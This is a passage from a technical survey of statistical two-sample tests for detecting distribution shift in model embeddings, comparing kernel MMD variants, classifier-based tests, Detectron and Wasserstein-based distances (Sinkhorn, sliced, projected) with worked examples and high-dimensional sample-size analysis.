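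The same cap makes MMD insensitive to how far a point has moved. The failing camera sent 1% of its embeddings far away and raised W1 by about 10, but it raises the squared MMD between the distributions by at most 0.0002, on a scale that goes up to 2. Once points have moved more than a few bandwidths, a Gaussian MMD can't rank faults by severity or follow a drift as it grows. Muandet and colleagues note that the Wasserstein distance bounds MMD from above, and for a Gaussian kernel the bound is W1/σ. A small W1 therefore guarantees a small MMD, but MMD can also be small when W1 is large.

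However, the insensitivity comes from the Gaussian kernel, not from MMD. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) includes the energy distance as a special case, which uses −d(x, y) in place of the kernel. Its squared value in the six-point example is 2 × 6/9, or about 1.3, and rises to 13.3 when the 6 moves to 60. But this version fails on the stray points with a p-value of 0.47, the same as W1. Kernel methods therefore also offer a choice between sensitivity to distance and robustness to outliers.

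### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth determines the scale of the differences a test can detect. If it is close to zero, no two distinct points count as similar, so every shuffle gives the same MMD and the test has no power.

If the bandwidth σ is very large, the squared MMD is approximately the squared difference in means divided by σ². In the earlier example where only the spread changes, from points at 4 and 6 to points at 0 and 10, the biased squared MMD is 1.07 with σ = 1 but only 0.000004 with σ = 100. At σ = 100, a chance difference of 1 between the means contributes about 0.0001, more than 20 times as much, so ordinary variation in the means would hide the change in spread.

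The sizes of these numbers alone do not show which bandwidth is better, because multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies the squared MMD by the same constant. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points this out and compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests instead.

The most common way to choose σ is the median rule, which sets it to the median distance between pairs of points in the pooled sample. In the six-point example, this gives σ = 1. Like a distance cap set from the pooled points, the rule causes no extra false alarms in a permutation test. Gretton and colleagues present it as a compromise between the two extremes and call it a heuristic.

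Setting a Gaussian kernel's bandwidth to the median distance between points works poorly when a shift is much finer than the overall spread of the data. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a dataset called Blob. Both distributions have nine clusters with the same centres, but the clusters are round in one and vary in shape in the other. About eight in nine pairs of points lie in different clusters, so the median distance reflects the gaps between clusters, while the shift is within each cluster. A smaller bandwidth helps, but a Gaussian kernel still treats every direction and every cluster alike.

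### Combining several kernels

An operator who doesn't know the scale of a shift can use several bandwidths at once. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) lists two established methods among the leading tests. MMDAgg runs a test for each bandwidth and combines the results with a correction for multiple testing. MMD-FUSE merges the squared MMDs into one statistic,

(1/λ) log(average over kernels of exp(λ · MMD²)),

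and uses that in a permutation test. With a small λ this is close to the average over the kernels, and with a large λ it is close to the maximum. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains why MMD-FUSE doesn't simply take the maximum: the maximum rises as kernels are added, whether or not they are relevant, and this can limit the test's power.

Adding kernels can also weaken a combined test. On Blob, *DUAL* (2025) compared a set of 20 kernels with random subsets of five and found that not every kernel contributes to power and that using more does not always help. Its method learns a varied set of kernels and reduces the influence of uninformative ones.

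### Kernels learned by a neural network

Liu and colleagues train a neural network to produce the kernel. Their "deep kernel" is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y),

where φ here is the trained network, κ is a Gaussian kernel on its outputs, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The network can learn to treat different regions of the data differently. The term with ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if training goes badly.

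The kernel's network is trained to maximise the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, because for large samples this ratio largely determines the test's power. If the objective were MMD alone, training could increase it by multiplying the kernel by a large constant, which doesn't improve the test.

Liu and colleagues train the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest, as with a learned witness function. Their theory suggests that the best fraction of the data to train on falls as the dataset grows.

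How much a deep kernel improves on a Gaussian one depends on the data. One experiment compared CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set that its creators had tried to make equivalent. Using about 1,000 images from each for training and another 1,000 for testing, the deep kernel detected a difference in 74% of runs, while a Gaussian kernel with its bandwidth tuned for power did so in 32%. With 400 real and 400 generated images of digits, the rates were over 99% and 36%. On a four-dimensional physics dataset with 3,000 points per sample, however, they were 40% and 38%.

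These tests used raw images, where a Gaussian kernel is a weak baseline. A monitor that computes MMD on embeddings already has a kind of deep kernel, although its network was trained for another task. Liu and colleagues accept that such features can work well but warn that they have to suit the shift. Training a new kernel makes most sense for large batches, since half of a batch of 64 provides only 32 current points for training.

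### Random Fourier features

With 10,000 points in each sample, an exact MMD needs about 200 million pairwise kernel values. Doubling both sample sizes quadruples that number. Gretton and colleagues give a faster estimator that uses each point only once and needs almost no memory. It suits data streams but is noisier.

Random Fourier features exploit the fact that a Gaussian kernel is a mixture of waves. Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, describes a monitoring system that uses them as follows:

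1. Draw D random frequency vectors w from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ in each coordinate, and a random phase b for each.
2. Turn every embedding x into D numbers, √(2/D) · cos(w·x + b).
3. Average these numbers over each sample.
4. Take the squared distance between the two averages as an estimate of the squared MMD.

With D = 500, the 20,000 points require 10 million cosines, and doubling the samples only doubles that number. Shuffling also takes little computation because it only requires new averages. Yang's system takes about half a second per check, which he considers suitable for periodic checks on batches.

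Approximating the kernel with random Fourier features saves computation but can reduce the test's power. Choi and Kim (2024) prove in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* that the approximate test is guaranteed to eventually detect every fixed shift only if the number of features grows without limit. With a fixed set of frequencies, the approximate kernel isn't characteristic, so it can't distinguish some pairs of distributions. They also prove that with a suitable number of features, the approximate test achieves the same minimax rate (worst-case guarantee) as the full test in less than quadratic time.

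### Error rates and theory

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) summarizes the advocates' case: kernel tests can detect general differences in any number of dimensions, they are consistent if the kernel is characteristic, and the user can choose a kernel to suit the data. Consistency means the power against any fixed shift approaches 100% as the samples grow. Researchers have also designed kernels that work directly on text strings and graphs, without an encoder.

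The claim about dimensions rests on a bound that Gretton and colleagues prove. If kernel values lie between 0 and K, then with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−ε²nm / 2K(n + m)) the biased estimate of MMD is within

2(√(K/n) + √(K/m)) + ε

of its true value. For a Gaussian kernel and 1,000 points per sample, the error is below 0.25 with at least 95% probability. With 100,000 points it is below 0.025. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound is the same for embeddings with two coordinates or 2,000. The error of a sample Wasserstein distance generally shrinks more slowly in high dimensions.

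This helps in estimating MMD, but it doesn't guarantee that a shift will be equally easy to detect in any dimension, because the true MMD can itself become very small. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) gives the standard benchmark for detection. The smallest difference between densities that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(4s + d)), where n is the sample size, d is the number of dimensions and s measures how smooth the difference is. If s is 2, halving the detectable difference takes about five times as much data in one dimension and 16 times as much in eight.

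English and colleagues say that kernel tests achieve this rate, while *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD* (2026) says that tests based on MMD fall short of the optimum. The two claims are probably compatible. The optimal results involve kernels that adapt to the problem, whereas an ordinary MMD with one fixed kernel compares average features without accounting for how much each feature varies.

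### Kernel tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly tries to fix specific weaknesses of MMD. The spectrally truncated test normalizes the difference in average features by their variability, much as a t-test divides a difference in means by its standard error. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) introduces a statistic whose large-sample distribution under the null hypothesis is known, which is meant to avoid the repeated computation that shuffling requires. The test can combine several kernels, which raised its power substantially in some simulations. Unlike a permutation test, it controls false alarms only approximately, because its threshold comes from the large-sample distribution.

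MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and the deep kernels of Liu and colleagues are still the usual methods to beat on power. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* includes all three among its six leading tests and applies the MMD-FUSE formula to its own modified MMD. *DUAL* tries to improve on such kernel combinations by learning the kernels. Each paper proposes its own test and chooses its own comparisons, so they don't establish which test is most powerful overall.

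English and colleagues also propose an alternative to kernel tests. They mix each reference point with each current point, for example in the ratio 3:1, and add random noise. They then compare the resulting distribution with the one produced by the reverse ratio, 1:3. If the reference and current distributions are equal, so are the two mixed distributions. The method needs no training and sets its threshold by permutation. They considered starting from optimal transport, since the best plan between equal distributions moves nothing, but rejected it because such a plan is hard to estimate from finite data. They report that their test matches or outperforms the best kernel tests in their experiments.

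## The case for classifier-based tests

The operator must choose a ground cost for a transport test or a kernel for a kernel test, and a poor choice can hide a shift. A classifier test instead learns from the samples how they differ. The operator trains a classifier to tell reference embeddings from current ones. If it does better than guessing on held-out embeddings, the two distributions differ.

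### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace the idea to a 2003 paper by Jerome Friedman and set out the version that most later work refers to. For two samples of equal size, it goes as follows:

1. Label every reference embedding 0 and every current embedding 1.
2. Shuffle the labelled points and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
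3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is further above one half than chance would readily produce.

If there is no shift, an embedding contains no information about its label, so each held-out prediction has a 1/2 chance of being right. The accuracy on n held-out points then has a mean of 1/2 and a standard error of 1/(2√n), which is 0.025 for 400 points, 200 from each sample. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, so the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.025, or about 54.1%. The classifier must get at least 217 of the 400 points right to raise an alarm.

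Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive an approximate formula for the power,

power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus one half and z is again 1.645. With 400 held-out points, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% raises an alarm 64% of the time, and one with 60% does so 99% of the time. More training points raise ε and more held-out points raise n, so the two compete for the same data.

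Operators often have far more reference points than current ones, and then an accuracy of one half is the wrong benchmark. With 900 reference points and 100 current ones, a classifier that always answers "reference" is right 90% of the time. The most accurate classifier will answer "current" only where the current distribution is more than nine times as dense as the reference distribution. If there is no such region, it answers "reference" for every point and the test misses the shift, even if the shift is large. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) shows that a small change to the classifier makes the test consistent again. An operator can also use only 100 of the reference points, or give errors on current points more weight in training.

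### Accuracy and total variation

Even a perfect classifier makes mistakes where the two distributions overlap. Let p and q be the densities of the reference and current distributions. The best strategy is to answer "reference" wherever p is larger and "current" wherever q is larger. Since half the points come from each distribution, its accuracy is

½ ∫ max(p, q) = ½ ∫ [½(p + q) + ½|p − q|] = ½ + ½ TV,

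where TV = ½ ∫ |p − q| is the total variation distance. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) writes out a similar derivation line by line, and *Mimic and Classify* (2018) lists the result as folklore.

For example, suppose the embedding space has three regions. The reference distribution puts 50%, 30% and 20% of its mass in them, and the current distribution puts 20%, 30% and 50%. The best accuracy a classifier can reach in telling the two distributions apart is ½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 65%. The total variation distance is ½(0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, and ½ + ½ × 0.3 is also 65%.

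A real classifier can at best match the accuracy of the optimal one. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, use this to show that the total variation distance is at least twice the amount by which a classifier's true accuracy exceeds one half. A true accuracy of 60% therefore means that the distributions differ in at least 20% of their mass, which is easier to interpret than a W1 of 3.

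However, total variation does not measure how far points have moved, so accuracy doesn't either. Suppose the reference distribution is uniform from 0 to 1 and the current distribution is the same but shifted right by θ. W1 equals θ. The best accuracy is 65% at θ = 0.3 and reaches 100% at θ = 1, where the overlap ends. At θ = 10 it is still 100%, although W1 is ten times its value at θ = 1.

Classifier accuracy can also fail to show which of two models is better on real data. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two simple generative models to images of handwritten ones from MNIST. One model's digits were visibly better than the other's, but a classifier distinguished both from the real digits with 100% accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab met the same problem when comparing image generators. They suggest measuring the area under the whole training curve, so that a pair of samples that takes longer to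 separate counts as closer. They also suggest using a classifier that maximises the margin between the samples while keeping its weights small. Small weights stop the classifier's score from changing too steeply, which is close to the restriction that defines the witness function for W1.

### Testing a learned score

Accuracy treats a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%. The AutoML two-sample test of Kübler and colleagues keeps the difference by comparing the two samples' average scores on held-out data. Accuracy is the special case in which the score can only be 0 or 1, and the gap between the averages is then exactly twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds one half.

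Liu and colleagues, who introduced deep kernels, had objected that training for accuracy isn't the same as training for power. Kübler and colleagues answer this with a short proof. Take any score, then shift and rescale it to fit the labels as well as possible. With equal sample sizes, its mean squared error is

¼ / (1 + r²),

where r is the gap divided by the measure of spread that determines a witness test's power. Whatever minimises the squared error therefore maximises the power. This means that an operator can use ordinary prediction software. They used AutoGluon, a program that tries many kinds of model and combines the best, with a limit of five minutes.

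They then repeated the experiments of *Failing Loudly*, running each of 33 simulated shifts five times on each of two image collections. The table gives the share of shifts each test detected at a 5% false alarm rate, by the number of images in each sample before splitting.

| Test | 20 images | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a classifier | 14% | 51% | 86% |
| Predicted probabilities of the same classifier | 19% | 61% | 87% |
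| Least-squares score on raw pixels (the default) | 24% | 62% | 87% |
| Least-squares score on the outputs of a pretrained classifier | 29% | 64% | 72% |
| MMDAgg | 28% | 52% | 79% |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 19% | 48% | 65% |

Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helped at every sample size shown and requires no extra computation. The default test beat both kernel tests at 500 images and above, but MMDAgg, which doesn't split the data, did better at 20 images.

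The fourth row is the most relevant to monitoring embeddings. Starting from ten pretrained outputs helped with small samples because there was less to learn. With 10,000 images, it did worse than starting from raw pixels, mostly because the pretrained outputs barely respond to noise. The test on raw pixels detected the faintest noise in 80% of runs, compared with 3% for the test on pretrained outputs.

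Other methods use the scores differently. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) turns each probability into odds. When the samples are the same size, a point with an 80% probability of being current is four times as likely under the current distribution as under the reference. Combining these ratios approximates the likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) trains a small network or a logistic regression on recent embeddings and monitors its AUC, the probability that a random current point scores higher than a random reference point. AUC is 0.5 when the scores don't separate the samples. It doesn't depend on a cutoff, but like accuracy it stops rising once the samples are completely separated.

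### Detectron

The classifier tests above check for any difference between the samples. Detectron, the method of *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), checks for changes in the inputs that could make a particular model less accurate. It relies on the fact that models that fit the training data equally well tend to agree on familiar inputs but can disagree on unfamiliar ones.

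1. Train a new model to give the correct answers on the original training data but to disagree with the deployed model on the new inputs, which need no labels.
2. Train further models in the same way on the new inputs where all the models still agree, up to five models in total.
3. Record the share of new inputs on which at least one of them disagrees with the deployed model.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times on batches of normal data of the same size.
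5. Raise an alarm if the new inputs produce more disagreement than about 95% of the normal batches.

Detectron doesn't split the new inputs, which helps most when they are scarce. It trains models to disagree on the new inputs and counts the disagreements on those same inputs. It does the same with each normal batch, so the comparison is fair. The paper compares Detectron with the ordinary classifier test and the deep-kernel MMD on batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, and reports better detection than existing methods, particularly for small batches.

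Calibration can require training up to 500 models, although an operator can do this in advance for a fixed batch size. Disagreement shows only that the training data don't determine the answer, so the deployed model may still be right.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes D3M, a later monitor based on disagreement that doesn't need the training data after deployment. It is designed to ignore harmless shifts, but its detection rates varied more from run to run.

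### Finding, scaling and explaining

The main argument for classifiers is that they find the relevant directions by themselves. Bischoff and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution with up to 1,000 coordinates and shifted one coordinate by one standard deviation. The best possible accuracy in separating shifted from unshifted points is 69%, regardless of the number of coordinates. They compared a classifier with MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages transport distances along random lines. As the number of coordinates grew, only the classifier consistently distinguished the shifted sample from an unshifted one. The comparison was a little unfair to the other two methods, because Bischoff and colleagues fixed MMD's kernel bandwidth and the number of random lines in advance.

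Lopez-Paz and Oquab got good results with a network that had only one hidden layer of 20 units. They used it to compare papers on different topics from a machine-learning conference, with 138 to 394 held-out papers. At a 1% false alarm rate, the network detected the difference in essentially every run for all five pairs of topics, while a standard MMD test did so in 88% to 100% of runs. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, MMD was very slightly better.

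Classifiers also scale well. After training, doubling the samples only doubles the computation, as with random Fourier features. Training takes longer, but the operator can cap how long it runs.

The scores also help explain an alarm. Someone can inspect the highest-scoring current inputs, which are the most typical of the new data, and the lowest-scoring reference inputs, which show what has gone missing. Kübler and colleagues illustrate this by removing the zeros from a set of digits. An ideal score then picks out zeros with certainty, since they occur only in the reference data.

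Lu and colleagues also use a classifier to locate shift in recordings from self-driving cars. They average its probability over the nearest neighbours of each embedding and flag regions where the average differs significantly from one half. In a synthetic test with a small local shift, the classifier was only 53.1% accurate, but its p-value was 0.012. W1 and MMD both gave 0.016, so all three detected the shift. For a much larger shift, the accuracy rose to 64.9% but none of the p-values changed, probably because each was already as low as its number of shuffles allowed. The classifier's advantage here was that its accuracy reflected the size of the shift and its local averages showed where the shift occurred.

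### Lost data and trivial differences

Splitting the data makes a classifier-based test less powerful. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) study two normal distributions that differ only in their means, using a linear classifier trained on half the data. The test's power improves with sample size at the best possible rate, which they had not expected because they thought prediction was a harder problem than testing. But the constant is worse, and for a faint shift in many dimensions their formulas imply that the test needs √(2π), or about 2.5, times as many points as the best test. Splitting accounts for a factor of 2, and counting correct answers instead of averaging a score accounts for the rest.

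Averaging a score therefore recovers part of the loss. Kübler and colleagues suggest recovering more by training a score on each half of the data and testing it on the other half. They note that this requires a new way to calculate p-values, because the two results depend on each other.

Small samples are a more serious problem. A batch of 64 current embeddings and 64 reference ones leaves 64 points for training and 64 for testing, which puts the accuracy threshold at about 60%. The classifier may also learn too little to reach the best possible accuracy. In an example from Bischoff and colleagues, that accuracy was 65%, but a classifier trained on too few points couldn't tell the two distributions apart. A network with too few hidden units also scored only about 50%. Pretrained embeddings and simple classifiers reduce the amount to learn, but the scores of 29% and 28% with 20 images suggest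 that they don't clearly make a classifier better than a kernel test that uses every point.

With plenty of data, a classifier can be too sensitive, because it will use any difference it can find, including trivial ones. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared real photographs with generated ones pixel by pixel, their classifiers were almost perfectly accurate whether the generated images looked good or bad, because the generators had left a faint checkerboard pattern in every image. MMD separated the images just as well, so the problem wasn't specific to classifiers. They then compared embeddings from a network pretrained on natural photographs, which made the results depend more on what the images looked like.

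A monitor that works on embeddings already has this protection, but only against details the encoder discards. Small differences in many coordinates can also add up. If every coordinate is independent and shifts by a quarter of its standard deviation, the best possible classifier is 55% accurate with one coordinate, 89% with 100 and over 99.99% with 1,000. The distributions do differ, so the detection is correct, but an operator who wants to ignore such a shift needs a different criterion, such as Detectron's.

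## How many samples each method needs in high dimensions

The standard version of the language model BERT produces embeddings with 768 coordinates, and a monitor may have only a few hundred current embeddings to test. In this setting, the transport distance between two samples can be a very poor estimate of the distance between the distributions they came from. Kernel tests also lose power in high dimensions, although they look much better in theory.

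### How slowly W1 converges

If each sample has n points with d > 2 coordinates, the error of the sample W1 shrinks, in the worst case, only in proportion to n^(−1/d). Ramdas and colleagues credit this rate to Richard Dudley and conclude that the original Wasserstein distance may not be a good choice for testing data with several variables. Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin later proved a bound with the same rate and gave examples of distributions for which the error shrinks this slowly. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (Maillard and Saumard, 2026) uses their bound to study permutation tests.

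In one dimension the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many points. In d dimensions, where d is greater than 2, halving it takes 2^d times as many. That is 8 times for d = 3, 1,024 times for d = 10 and about 10²³¹ times for d = 768.

This is because a plan can only move mass to points in the other sample. A ball half as wide has 1/2^d of the volume, so halving the distance to the nearest destination takes 2^d times as many points. No realistic amount of data makes up for this when d is 768. Going from 1,000 points to a million reduces n^(−1/768) by less than 1%.

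### Intrinsic dimension

Embeddings rarely fill their whole space. If the inputs vary in only ten independent ways, their embeddings may lie on a curved ten-dimensional surface inside the 768-dimensional space. Jonathan Weed and Francis Bach proved in 2019 that the convergence rate then depends on the dimension of the surface, called the intrinsic dimension, not the number of coordinates. Maillard and Saumard note that in the simplest case, where the data lie on a flat subspace, W1 converges as it would in that smaller space.

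With an intrinsic dimension of 10, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many points instead of 10²³¹ times. Convergence is still slow, since going from 1,000 points to a million roughly halves the error.

Real embeddings also vary slightly in other directions, so they lie near a surface instead of exactly on it. Weed and Bach show that the faster rate can still apply until the error becomes as small as that variation.

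An operator can estimate the effective dimension by measuring the typical distance between two samples of normal data at several sample sizes. If doubling the sample size lowers that distance from 3.0 to 2.8, the data behave as if they had about ten dimensions, because 2.8/3.0 and 2^(−1/10) are both about 0.93.

### A small shift in 768 dimensions

The worst case is a distribution that fills the space, such as a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions. The expected squared distance between two independent points is 2 × 768 = 1,536, so they are typically about 39.2 apart. About 95% of these distances lie between 37 and 41.

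If the current distribution moves by a distance of 1 in some direction, the true W1 rises from 0 to 1. But the expected squared distance between a reference point and a current point only rises from 1,536 to 1,537, so the typical distance rises by about 0.013. The sample W1 is a little below 39 because the transport plan pairs points that are closer than typical, but it is large with or without the shift.

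A permutation test can still detect a shift, because the shuffled distances contain almost the same large offset. The result depends on how far the original distance lies above the shuffled ones, relative to how much they fluctuate.

In this example the gap is about 0.006, only about half of 0.013, because shuffling puts shifted points in both groups and so raises the shuffled distances too. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test has about 90% power if the shuffled distances have a standard deviation of 0.002, but only about 9% if the standard deviation is 0.02. The convergence rate of W1 doesn't determine this standard deviation, so a test can be usable even when its estimate of the distance is poor.

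However, W1 is an inefficient way to find this particular shift. When there is no shift and each sample has 1,000 points, the squared distance between the sample means averages 1.54, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The shift raises the average to 2.54, so a test that compared only the means would almost never miss it.

### Why kernel tests lose power

MMD's estimation error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, but the true MMD can shrink until the error obscures it. In another 2015 paper, *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance Based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues argued that people had confused estimating MMD accurately with detecting a shift.

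They also argued that adding coordinates had made the task easier in some experiments, because small shifts in every coordinate add up. Under a "fair" alternative, adding coordinates doesn't make the two distributions any easier to tell apart in principle, and the power of kernel tests falls as the number of dimensions grows.

The mean shift of length 1 is fair in this sense. Its squared MMD is about 0.18 with one coordinate and a bandwidth of 1, but only about 0.0004 with 768 coordinates, where the median rule sets the bandwidth to about 39.

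With the median bandwidth, MMD also becomes almost a comparison of means. Nearly all distances lie between 37 and 41, and over that range the Gaussian kernel is almost linear in squared distance. If it were exactly linear, the three averages in the MMD formula would reduce to a constant times the squared distance between the means.

We can therefore approximate the power of MMD here by the power of a test that compares means. With 64 points in each sample, that test detects the shift about 98% of the time with 10 coordinates but only about 20% of the time with 768. The noise in the squared difference between means grows as √d, so the number of points needed to keep the same power also grows roughly as √d. The number needed to estimate W1 grows much faster, as 2^d, but that is the requirement for estimating the distance, not for detecting a shift.

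Shifts that don't change the means are harder for MMD to detect. Gao and Shao report a theoretical result by Zhu and Shao (2021) that when data has far more coordinates than points, MMD permutation tests mainly detect differences in the means and in the sum of the coordinates' variances. The tests can miss a change in how the coordinates depend on each other if each coordinate's own distribution stays the same. But Gao and Shao prove that with a more moderate number of dimensions, their standardized version of MMD can detect such changes with high power.

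### Rates in different metrics

Maillard and Saumard calculate the separation rate of a permutation test, which is how large the true distance must be to guarantee a chosen power. The rate is proportional to n^(−1/d) for W1 in the worst case when d is greater than 2, and to 1/√n for MMD with a Gaussian kernel in any number of dimensions.

The first rate is a value of W1 and the second is a value of MMD, and the same shift can be large in one metric and small in the other. In 768 dimensions, the mean shift of length 1 has a W1 of 1 but an MMD of only 0.02. Because this shift's value is smaller in MMD, as is the value needed to detect a shift, the rates alone don't show that MMD needs far fewer points.

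The guarantees can also be very conservative. With 1,000 points in each sample and a false alarm rate of 5%, the bound guarantees 85% power only if the MMD is at least about 0.63. The mean shift has an MMD about 30 times smaller, yet the comparison of means shows that 1,000 points are plenty to detect it. To choose the better test, we have to compare their power on the same shift with the same number of points.

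### Computing cost

Exact transport is slow to compute as well as hard to estimate. Ramdas and colleagues note that the running time of known exact algorithms grows faster than n³. Doubling the sample size therefore makes each calculation take more than eight times as long, and a permutation test with 500 shuffles needs 501 calculations.

According to Gao and Shao, MMD takes (n + m)² × d operations, multiplied by the number of shuffles in a permutation test. Storing the kernel values avoids most of the repeated computation. Their standardized statistic needs no shuffles because it takes its threshold from a normal distribution, but this makes its false alarm rate approximate.

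Several alternatives to exact transport need less computation. Most also converge faster, because they make it harder for the distance to fit random noise. According to Wang, Gao and Xie (2020) in *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance*, the class of witness functions must be rich enough to distinguish any two distributions, but small enough that the largest gap it finds between two samples from the same distribution falls quickly towards zero as the samples grow.

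### Sinkhorn divergence

The Sinkhorn divergence makes the transport plan smoother. It starts from the usual cost matrix C and valid plans P, and adds a penalty for concentrating mass on a few pairs:

minimise Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log(nm Pᵢⱼ)

The penalty is zero when every reference point sends the same mass to every current point and positive otherwise, so a larger ε spreads the mass more evenly.

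The best plan always has the form Pᵢⱼ = aᵢ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) bⱼ, and Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the numbers aᵢ and bⱼ as follows:

1. Compute exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) for every pair.
2. Rescale each row so that it adds up to 1/n.
3. Rescale each column so that it adds up to 1/m, which slightly disturbs the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns are both close enough to their targets.

Each pass takes about nm multiplications for samples of n and m points, or a million when both have 1,000, and runs well on parallel hardware. The smoothed problem also has only one best plan, which avoids the ties that can make the choice of an exact plan arbitrary.

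Let T be the minimum that the algorithm finds. Because the plan spreads mass out, T is usually not zero even between a sample and itself. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this:

S = T(reference, current) − ½ T(reference, reference) − ½ T(current, current)

If the cost is ordinary distance, S approaches W1 as ε approaches zero, and half the squared energy distance, a form of MMD, as ε grows without limit. Ramdas and colleagues used this link to connect transport tests with kernel tests. In the earlier example, with reference points at 0, 1 and 2 and current points at 1, 2 and 6, S is 2 when ε is close to zero and 0.67 when ε is very large.

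For a fixed ε and a smooth cost such as squared distance, the error of the divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as Genevay, Chizat and colleagues proved in 2019. But their bound includes a factor that grows roughly as ε^(−d/2) when ε is small. A small ε therefore again requires many samples in high dimensions, while a large ε makes the divergence less sensitive to fine differences and the plan less informative about which points moved where.

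A small ε also causes numerical problems. With distances of 39 and ε = 0.05, every entry in step 1 is exp(−780), which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Working with logarithms avoids this, but the algorithm still needs more passes as ε shrinks.

### Sliced and max-sliced distances

In one dimension, W1 needs no solver, only sorting. The sliced Wasserstein distance takes advantage of this by averaging W1 along many lines:

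sliced W1 = average over random directions u of W1(u·x, u·y)

Projecting both samples onto L directions takes about L(n + m)d multiplications, and the method also needs L sorts. For 100 directions, 768 coordinates and 1,000 points in each sample, the projections take about 154 million multiplications. A permutation test only has to compute the projections once, because shuffling doesn't change them.

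According to Wang and colleagues, the error of the sliced distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under mild conditions, but calculating the distance accurately takes many random directions. Averaging over these directions also dilutes some shifts. In 768 dimensions, a random line is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so a mean shift of length 1 moves the data only about 0.03 along the line on average. Two samples of 1,000 points from the same standard normal distribution differ by more than that along a line by chance, about 0.06. This helps explain why the sliced distance did badly when Bischoff and colleagues shifted only one of up to 1,000 coordinates.

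The max-sliced distance uses the direction that separates the samples most:

max-sliced W1 = maximum over directions u of W1(u·x, u·y)

This recovers the full shift of 1 between the two distributions. But when the method is applied to samples, the search over directions can also find accidental differences. With 64 points in each sample, the two sample means are about 4.9 apart along the line through them when there is no shift, and about 5.0 apart when there is one. With 1,000 points, the distances are about 1.2 and 1.6.

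The search projects and sorts the points repeatedly, and it may stop at a direction that is only locally optimal. A permutation test must repeat the search for every shuffle.

### The projected Wasserstein test

The projected Wasserstein distance extends the search from one direction to k directions at right angles to each other:

projected W1 = maximum over A of W1(Aᵀx, Aᵀy), where A has d rows and k perpendicular columns of length 1

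With k = 1 this is the max-sliced distance, and with k = d it is the ordinary W1. A larger k can capture differences that don't appear along any single line, such as a change in how two coordinates vary together, but it also slows convergence.

Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/k), apart from logarithmic factors, when k is greater than 2. At that rate, halving the error with k = 3 takes about 8 times as many points, whether the embeddings have 60 coordinates or 768. The number of coordinates can still affect the bound, which also contains a term that grows with the length of the embedding vectors. That length is about √d for a standard normal distribution.

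The thresholds derived from theory are too conservative in practice, so the paper uses a permutation test with k = 3 and 100 shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a larger distance than the original, which is not included in the count. At a nominal 5% level, this allows a false alarm rate of about 5.9%.

They tested the method on normal distributions with 75 or 100 points in each sample. In one experiment, the mean of the first coordinate moved by 1, with 60 or 120 coordinates in total. In the other, the variance of the first two coordinates rose from 1 to 4, with 30 or 60 coordinates in total. They report that the method had more power than MMD, especially in high dimensions. However, they compared it only with MMD using the median bandwidth, and both shifts affected so few coordinates that three directions could capture them completely.

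An alternative is to choose the directions from the reference data alone. Thorp, Peiris and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Space Validation of High-Dimensional Models by Comparing Sample Quantiles*, use the principal axes, along which the reference data vary most. This avoids a search that could pick up accidental differences, but it can miss a shift along an axis that was left out. They also suggest checking whether the chosen axes explain the same share of the variance in both samples.

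### The Fréchet distance

The exact formula for W2 between two normal distributions extends to any number of coordinates. If their means are μ₁ and μ₂ and their covariance matrices are Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

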